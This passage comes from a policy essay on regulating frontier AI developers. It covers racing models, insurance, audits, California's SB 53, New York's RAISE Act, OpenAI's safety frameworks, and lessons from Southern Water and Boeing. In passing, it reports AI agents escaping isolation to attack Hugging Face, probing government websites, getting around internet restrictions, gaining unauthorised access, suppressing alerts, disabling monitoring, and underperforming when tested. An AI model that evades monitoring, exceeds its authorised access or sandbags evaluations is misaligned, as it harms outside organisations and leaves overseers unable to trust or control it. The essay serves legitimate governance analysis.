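But the same theory favours private companies for designing weapons, because innovation is very important there and the government can specify how a weapon must perform. Frontier AI also needs innovation, but safe conduct is hard to specify, as it is for prisons, because nobody has thought of many of the dangerous things an agent might do.

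Hart and colleagues would also keep armed forces public because a government can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects him of treason. It would have to wait for a private army to break its contract, and that might be too late. A legal power to halt training before any breach would give the state some of this advantage without requiring it to run the laboratory. Their theory assumes that the government wants what the public wants. They think the case for private provision is stronger where patronage is a severe problem inside the government.

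### Racing between rivals

In the launch example, the company has no competitors. Competitors make waiting more expensive and can also make it less useful, since a rival may release something equally dangerous in the meantime.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. It then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' "enmity" towards each other ranges from 0, when they don't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

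If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it rises to 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero.

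A public-interest mandate could lower enmity, because a company that wants AI to benefit everyone should care less about who builds it. OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI would be an example, if kept. But a mandate could also raise enmity, because directors who believe that their company is the responsible one have an extra reason to dread losing to a rival.

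In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to show how much racing matters. In his model, each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's future profits, but a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A developer slows down only if another month of delay reduces the accumulated hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start helps.

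With three developers, Gan's figures give a hurdle of about 8.3 percent a month. Of that, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from each developer ignoring its rivals' losses, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If the three acted as one, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent a month. A period of development that takes 18 months when they race would take 69, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent.

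These figures come from scenarios, and the contest's large role in them partly reflects an assumption. Gan assumed that developers spend half their computing power on research and set κ to produce that result. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and acting together falls from 65 percent to 44 percent, averaged over two ways of calculating it. Even the coordinated pace may not be safe enough for the public, because Gan counts only the developers' losses.

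His result about acting alone is more relevant to mandates. If one developer slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 percent to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the same limit bound all three developers. Even a mandate that worked perfectly at one company would therefore leave most of the danger.

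Companies that care only about profit might still restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. When capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high levels restraint is stable but racing is not. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society, as a public-interest mandate is supposed to make them do.

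This is a good reply to the claim that racing is inevitable, but it covers only disasters that also ruin the developers. Two profit-seeking rivals have much less reason to hold back when the risk is a cyberattack that closes hospitals but leaves the developer in business.

The two racing models also give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is usually more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team case above, that knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model choose their safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and adjust. Developers release new AI systems every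 few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. Its result supports requiring developers to disclose what they have built.

There is a little experimental evidence that people respond to rivals in this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half but increased their own risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, or when they had fallen behind. But these were exploratory findings from 338 players. The preregistered hypotheses failed, including the prediction that people would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The players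 were also risking only their own winnings.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include an unconditional pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

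The racing models predict this kind of change, and Anthropic's mandate did not prevent it. The change can be defended on safety grounds, since a company that pauses alone may achieve little and hand the lead to someone less careful. But the new condition does not require Anthropic to pause when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

Both leading companies with public-interest mandates paused some work later in the year. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training models for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote at the end of that month that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

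OpenAI went further in September, when it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

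So competition does not make stopping impossible. OpenAI gave up something of value even though no court or regulator ordered it to. The episode fits Fudenberg and Koh's account fairly well, since a run of frightening incidents would raise the companies' estimates of the danger and make restraint look more profitable.

It is much harder to tell whether the mandates contributed. By September OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and further attacks could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. Few businesses want to buy an agent that ignores its limits, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been sensible product management as well as a precaution. The profit-seeking company in the launch example would also wait if the month's delay cost it $1 billion instead of $2 billion. A long delay to a model that customers wanted, and that endangered only outsiders, would be far better evidence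 that directors were considering harm to other people. None of the 2026 decisions clearly fits that description. The companies also made them after seeing their agents misbehave, whereas a mandate is most needed when even the first accident would be catastrophic.

### Customers, insurers and investors

Some people expect the market to align profit with public safety by itself, because an unsafe developer can harm its customers, insurers and shareholders.

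Customers can punish only the harms they notice, and they have the most reason to punish harm to themselves. Hart and colleagues similarly argue that competition works less well in hospitals than in schools because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly fourteenfold in a year, according to *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times by the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang. The company has also reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Customers did not desert it, though its revenue might have grown even faster without the incidents.

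Insurers could do more, since they employ people to assess risk and can charge careless companies higher premiums. The first difficulty is getting developers to buy enough insurance. In the launch example, 70% of the premium for a $1 trillion policy would go toward losses that the company could not pay itself. Shavell concluded that such companies will often buy too little insurance or none.

The state could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer could see the developer's precautions and price them accurately, launching immediately would add $5 billion to the premium, and the company would wait. If the insurer couldn't tell a careful launch from a hasty one, it would charge the same for both, so the company would save nothing by waiting and would have even less reason to take care than when its own $300 billion was at stake. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability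 Insurance* (2005) confirms that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't.

Insurers can check fairly easily whether a data centre has a particular lock. They would find it much harder to judge whether staff investigate strange behaviour or explain it away, which is closer to what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack. Compulsory insurance would therefore depend on verification and could not replace it. Insurers have limited assets too, so a $1 trillion policy from a company worth $100 billion would only move the shortfall from the developer to the insurer.

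Zhang puts more hope in the stock market. She argues that once ordinary people's savings and pensions depend on AI developers, investors will become powerful advocates for safety, because a catastrophic accident could wipe out the value of their shares. Some investors might also consider harm to other companies, since a pension fund that owns shares in banks and hospital companies would lose money if those companies were attacked.

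Still, a shareholder in a single developer can lose only the value of the shares. In the launch example, that shareholder agrees with management that waiting isn't worth $2 billion. Investors may push for better protection against accidents that would hurt the share price and for less caution about everything else. At Anthropic, they would also struggle to make managers listen, since the founders can outvote them.

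### Audited safety controls

Zhang's more specific proposal borrows from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires a company's management to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Many listed companies must also have an independent auditor verify those controls. Zhang would add comparable rules for critical AI safety controls, with continuous oversight, regular outside assessments, and regulatory scrutiny of any material weakness.

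The proposal suits the failures of 2026 quite well. After investigating its four incidents, Anthropic blamed them on miscommunication with an outside testing partner and on poorly configured and poorly secured test environments. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who asked which tests had monitoring and checked that it was switched on might have found that gap without having to predict what the agents would do. Managers who had to sign a public assessment would also have a personal reason to ask about monitoring.

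Securities law protects investors, whose losses are limited to the value of their shares. A weakness that could cost the company $300 billion would clearly matter to them, but the risk of it costing outsiders another $700 billion would not affect the share price. Safety rules would therefore need a separate test of seriousness based on harm to the public. Rules for listed companies would also miss a developer that stayed private. And an audit of controls would check whether the company followed the precautions it chose, not whether those precautions were adequate.

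Such audits would also not affect how fast companies develop their models. Gan makes this criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee, but it does not limit how fast they develop models. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. The reduction would be larger if developers did not respond by putting more of their computing power into research and racing harder.

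A limit on speed would have to bind all the main rivals to achieve most of its benefit. Companies that negotiated one among themselves could face antitrust problems. Lawyers have already raised this concern about the accord's regular meetings on safety standards. A public authority could impose a limit without that difficulty, but it would have to decide how much delay the public should accept.

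## Rules the company writes and the state enforces

California and New York require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan, and the state can punish a developer that doesn't. This is easier for the state than setting safety limits itself, which would take detailed knowledge of models that change every few months.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) studies rules that make a company examine its own hazards and plan how to control them. These management-based rules do not prescribe equipment, such as a chimney filter, or limit a result, such as the amount of smoke released. American meat plants, for example, must work out where contamination could enter, decide how to prevent it at each point, and keep records that inspectors can check.

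Enforced self-regulation gives the state more to do. In the version that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a company writes its own rules, but a regulator has to approve them, and breaking an approved rule is an offence. The company's compliance staff do most of the checking and must tell the regulator if managers overrule them.

Coglianese and Lazer think management-based rules suit industries in which companies differ a lot and regulators find it hard to measure results. Frontier AI fits both conditions, because a developer's weak points depend on how it built its systems, and nobody can count the catastrophes that safety measures have prevented.

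The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack illustrates the kind of detail that only a company knows. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. Rules this detailed would probably be out of date by the time a regulator had consulted on them, but OpenAI wrote its own only after its agents had attacked another company.

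Some evidence suggests that planning requirements change what companies do. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared American factories in states that did and did not make them plan for pollution prevention, and found that factories with planning duties reduced their toxic releases more. Those factories also had to report their releases in pounds every year, so officials and neighbours could see whether the plans were working, but nobody has a comparable figure for the danger from a frontier model.

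### What California's SB 53 requires

California's law, SB 53, replaced a more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, left its section on third-party audits out of SB 53. Newsom signed the new law in September 2025, and it is based on the "trust but verify" principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

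Two thresholds determine who must comply, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with few customers could train an equally dangerous model and have much lighter duties.

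A large developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how the company uses national and international standards, how it decides that a risk has crossed a threshold, and what it does then. The company must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish its reasons for any material change. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

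A developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a transparency report with information including the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and a description of any third-party involvement, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). A company that used no third parties can say so in its report.

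Some dangers arise long before release, because a company's own staff use its models first. A large developer must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes in writing.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. The public will learn about incidents mainly from anonymised annual reports, which the office must begin issuing by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

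The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what is required, makes materially false statements about its compliance, or does not follow its own framework. Members of the public cannot sue over these violations.

The smallest company that counts as a large developer earns the maximum fine of $1 million in about 18 hours. In the earlier launch example, waiting a month left the company $500 million worse off, so it would prefer to wait only if it expected more than 500 maximum fines. A public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might hurt it far more than a fine, especially if it is publicly traded.

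The definition of an incident is also narrower than it sounds. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the files that contain it), counts only if someone dies or is injured. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. It would have been reportable only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did evade their isolation, but lawyers could dispute whether that amounted to deception. The attack is the most serious known incident of its kind, and a reporting law should clearly cover it.

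SB 53 also leaves out the approval stage in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme. No official has to judge a framework adequate before it takes effect, so California enforces rules that only the company has approved.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have held developers to a standard of adequacy as well as compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill in December, and the final law dropped the prohibition and adopted most of California's structure.

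The remaining differences mainly strengthen New York's oversight. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also setting up a frontier AI office inside its Department of Financial Services. The office will be funded by fees on developers and will have the power to write rules.

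Which office receives the reports may matter more than the fines. California gave the reports to an agency that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. New York chose an office whose staff already supervise banks and insurers and are used to asking a company why its own risk controls failed. That office will still need people who understand frontier models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News, so there is no record to judge yet.

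### Putting "trust but verify" into practice

Supporters of SB 53 present it as a way to learn what later laws should require. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as structured transparency, which builds evidence without halting the technology's development. The Carnegie study of November 2026, by Singer and colleagues, similarly argues that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early, but that the harm may already have happened if they wait for proof. A law that makes companies disclose their evidence gives the state information to act on in the meantime.

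The study is mostly a guide for the officials who have to implement this. They must decide which companies to include, how much detail to demand in a framework, and which of many incident reports to look at first. Singer and colleagues conclude that California also needs a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over building better AI.

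This fairly candid list implies that the state can't yet do much of the verifying, partly because of the shortage of people. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. The state gained an expert, but the companies it oversees are recruiting from the same small group.

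The officials' decision about detail is probably the most consequential, because the state can't do much with a vague framework.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Critics of this kind of law worry that enforcing a company's promises will lead it to promise less. A developer can face a penalty for breaking a commitment but not for omitting one, so a cautious lawyer would delete everything the law doesn't require. OpenAI is an unusually good test case because it wrote one safety framework before California's law existed and another to comply with it.

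OpenAI's older framework is the *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025. The *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 and is the company's official framework under SB 53. It also summarises OpenAI's practices for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Stricter text |
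|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Governance |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control | Governance |
| A model at the highest level of cyber or biological danger | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Preparedness |
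| A model one level below | Security controls and misuse safeguards that meet a "High" standard | "Appropriate" mitigations | Preparedness |
| Agents that only staff use | Applies if they substantially advance the frontier | Applies in some cases, to the risk of evading oversight | Preparedness |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible | OpenAI may seek it | Preparedness, slightly |
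| A rival that releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on conditions | No such clause | Governance |
| Changes to the framework | Review at least once a year | Annual assessment, with reasons for material changes published within 30 days | Governance |

The Preparedness Framework and the newer framework define almost identical levels of danger. In both, the highest cyber level describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But the Preparedness Framework attaches a consequence to reaching that level, while the newer framework's tables contain only descriptions and examples. The newer framework allows continued development where the remaining risk is acceptable, which may imply that OpenAI should stop where it isn't. A court would have to infer that rule, and OpenAI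 decides what risk is acceptable.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. Two employees of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, helped write its review. The review is right about the halt to development but overstates the contrast on outside testing, since the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI decide whether that testing is warranted. Not For Private Gain also objects that the newer framework does not put the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, in charge of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. This does make the newer framework less clear, although under the older one the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

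The review gives little attention to where the newer framework is stronger. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI lowered its threshold to match. The law requires companies to publish reasons for changes, and OpenAI promised to do so. Where the law only requires a company to describe its approach, as with outside assessment, OpenAI described one that commits it to very little. OpenAI's one numerical departure from the law also favours the company, because its definition mentions more than 50 deaths while the law counts serious injuries too. OpenAI's definition is not exhaustive, so this may be careless drafting.

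Covering more risks does not always add much either. OpenAI's newer framework includes manipulation, but the company calls its approach exploratory and sets no levels for it. The 2025 framework gave AI self-improvement its own category, with a number that someone could check. AI would count as critical if it produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and could keep that up for several months. The newer framework puts self-improvement under loss of control and drops the number.

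OpenAI (2026) gives a reasonable explanation for having two documents. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the newer document explains how the company meets specific legal requirements. The older framework also has to change as research advances, and its definitions do not depend on a statute's computing thresholds. A company might well hesitate to try a safety practice if abandoning it later could bring a lawsuit. OpenAI still intends to follow both documents, so on this account nothing has been lost.

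The timing casts some doubt on that explanation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it had promised against a misaligned model. OpenAI denied it. They disagreed over whether a model at the High cyber level always needs those safeguards for large-scale internal use, or only if it can also act on its own for long periods. The framework's list of required safeguards supports the stricter reading, but its description of the risk supports the looser one. Three months later, OpenAI published a framework for the regulators that contains neither passage. OpenAI had other reasons to write the new framework, including European law, so the timing is suggestive at most.

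Companies also weaken promises that nobody can enforce. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but that its April 2025 revision opened the way to releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Newsom did not sign SB 53 until five months later. Competition explains that change at least as well as fear of liability would have, and the same is true of Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unconditional pledge to pause.

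The strongest promise in OpenAI's unenforceable Preparedness Framework was to halt development of models with critical cyber capabilities until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI soon had to decide whether to honour it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused a significant number of workloads but let some Astra training and evaluation continue under new security requirements.

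Those requirements might count as the missing safeguards. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising, because the company had not yet put the new standards into the framework when it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Both readings are defensible. Because the promise to halt was not in the enforceable framework, the attorney general could not ask a court to decide between them, and OpenAI was left to interpret its own promise.

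The objection is partly right, because OpenAI's enforceable commitments are vaguer than its voluntary ones where the law allows vagueness, though stricter where the law is specific. The state could address this by specifying more, including what a company must do when a model reaches a dangerous level. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Newsom's advisers proposed baseline standards in November, and these could include such requirements. Officials would then need some of the knowledge that justified leaving the rules to companies, but less than they would need to write the whole plan.

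### A promise that nobody can enforce

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence makes more generous promises but provides no way to enforce them. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. According to NDTV Profit, he called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He has since named Jay Clayton to lead his administration's work on the subject, but Clayton could not fine a company for ignoring the accord.

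The accord has two advantages over SB 53. It adds an outside auditor or evaluator, which Wiener had to leave out of his law, and a company that objected to regulation by California could still sign it. But the companies accepted the auditor in a document that carries no penalty, just as OpenAI put its promise to halt development in the framework that California doesn't enforce. Congress could make the accord's terms compulsory, but the administration's main legal effort has been a December 2025 executive order that discourages states from regulating AI.

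A company can still face legal trouble over a voluntary promise if it misleads people. In California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices. OpenAI replies that it has been open about a problem that every major developer faces. If Bonta wins, keeping a promise out of the official framework will protect a company less than its lawyers may have hoped, and they might then advise it to make fewer promises anywhere.

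### English water companies

Since about 2010, under a system called operator self-monitoring, water companies in England have taken most of the samples that show whether the treated wastewater leaving a sewage works meets the limits in its permit. The Environment Agency sets those limits, audits the sampling and can prosecute. Self-monitoring was cheaper for the state, and the companies had the staff and laboratories.

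Southern Water found a way to pass wastewater tests without treating the sewage properly. Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator, reported in 2019 that staff knew when samples were due and arranged for no wastewater to leave a works at those times, for example by taking it away in tankers. A sample missed for lack of flow did not count against the works. Ofwat required the company to pay £126 million in penalties and customer rebates. In a separate criminal case, a judge fined Southern Water £90 million in 2021 for thousands of illegal discharges between 2010 and 2015.

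Southern's deception was extreme, but weak reporting was common at other companies too. In 2021, as companies fitted new equipment to measure how much sewage their works were treating, several told regulators that they might be releasing untreated sewage illegally. The Environment Agency and Ofwat opened investigations that covered more than 2,000 treatment works. Earlier reports could have been wrong without anyone lying, because many works had lacked the instruments to measure whether they were complying.

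Monitoring instruments have helped, even though the companies run them. By the end of 2023, every storm overflow in England had a monitor that recorded when it discharged and for how long. The published results were terrible, with about 3.6 million hours of discharges in 2023 alone, and anyone could use them to compare companies. A gap in a continuous record is also easier to spot than a conveniently timed gap between samples.

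The Independent Water Commission, led by the former central banker Jon Cunliffe, recommended in July 2025 that the government rebuild the whole system of water regulation. It called for more automatic monitoring, more public data, and outside checks on what companies report. The government promised to replace operator self-monitoring with what it calls open monitoring, and to merge the industry's regulators into one. A white paper in January 2026 added plans for unannounced inspections and regular checks on the condition of equipment. The companies will still operate the works and much of the measuring equipment, but they are meant to lose control over when measurements happen and who sees them.

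### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aircraft makers do some of the government's certification work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety standards and issues the final approval, but it authorises selected employees of a manufacturer to check on the agency's behalf that a design meets them. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under the system.

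Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but during development it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Key FAA engineers did not know about the change, and the agency left much of the final safety review to Boeing.

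The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found several points at which Boeing employees could have reported safety concerns. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 survey of these representatives, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

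Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid simulator training for pilots moving to the new model, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they needed it. Describing MCAS as a minor addition to a familiar system helped to avoid that training. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and by forbidding them to interfere with employees who act for the FAA. It kept delegation, presumably because replacing it would still have required 10,000 new officials.

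### Whether AI developers share these weaknesses

Southern Water's staff knew which samples would count. AI developers know much more about their own tests, since they design them, schedule them and decide which scores are worrying. Unlike a sewage sample, a model can also distort its own result. Even the lowest level of loss-of-control risk in OpenAI's newer framework includes a model that can recognise an evaluation when prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed to.

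In both industries, missing evidence looked the same as a good result. A sewage works without a sample was not recorded as failing, and OpenAI's monitors raised no alarm about the cyber evaluations because nobody had set them to run on those evaluations. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint also refers to an OpenAI report from October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator that relies on a developer's monitoring should therefore treat a gap in the records as a failure until the company explains it.

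Like Boeing, developers also change their products after the assessment, and they do so far more often. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but the developer is the first to judge whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a better practice, introduced since July, of reviewing a model's safety before it moves from research to internal use and again before it reaches the public. The company now also thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access. The enforceable framework of May 2026 doesn't commit OpenAI to either practice, although it does promise restricted connections by default.

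The staff who make these judgements are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives, who formally acted for the FAA, though that arrangement worked badly. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group act for OpenAI, and California has no say in who belongs to the group. Ayres and Braithwaite's rule that compliance staff must report to the regulator when managers overrule them would fit here quite easily, but neither SB 53 nor the newer framework includes it.

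Outsiders can help detect problems with AI models, a protection that aircraft passengers lack. Thousands of people can test a model once it is public, but they can't test one that only the company's staff are using. The victim of the July attack noticed it before OpenAI understood what its agents had done, but by then the attack had begun.

The regulators differ even more than the companies. The FAA had detailed standards for a safe aircraft, could refuse to approve a design, and could ground the whole fleet. SB 53 gives California no equivalent of any of these, though the emergency shutdown power that Newsom's advisers want would resemble the power to ground a fleet. The 737 MAX crashes show the danger of relying on that power alone. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency warned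 pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

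## What an outside verifier must see to reach a conclusion

The FAA approved the 737 MAX while some of its key engineers did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. An auditor of an AI developer can make a similar mistake even if nobody lies. For example, an auditor who tested ChatGPT thoroughly in June 2026 would have learned nothing about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because those agents ran inside OpenAI and most of them used a model that was not available to the public.

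An auditor can be right about the part of a company they examined but wrong to extend the conclusion to the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A company's best-known product may be safe while an internal tool has much wider permissions. Staff may change a filter the week after the audit, or combine two safe components into an unsafe system. A company may also protect its public product well but leave the files containing the model exposed. To rule out these errors, auditors need access to more of the company.

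### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor's conclusion depends on trusting the company. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the audit can find | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with the option of switching off some filters; a few internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company says about its training and practices |
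| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; past incidents; decision records; staff from several departments | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | The internals of every model; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
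| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus records that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware, and short-notice visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 audit typically lasts a few weeks. The auditors might report that they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the auditors can report something more useful, such as that they repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1, then the highest level anyone had achieved, as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

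Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, infeasible because some of the necessary tools were not ready. To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor has to account for the company's computing power, which is technically difficult. AAL-3 also requires several years of automated monitoring, paid for by someone other than the company. For AAL-4, auditors would need hardware that can prove which programs it ran and cryptographic records that even a determined cheater could not alter without being detected. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

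### What each kind of access adds

Testers who have only the public product see how the model behaves with the company's filters and current settings in place. Access to early versions lets them find problems before customers do. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, and outside teams examined GPT-5 in areas including deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. The version they test may still differ from the one the company releases.

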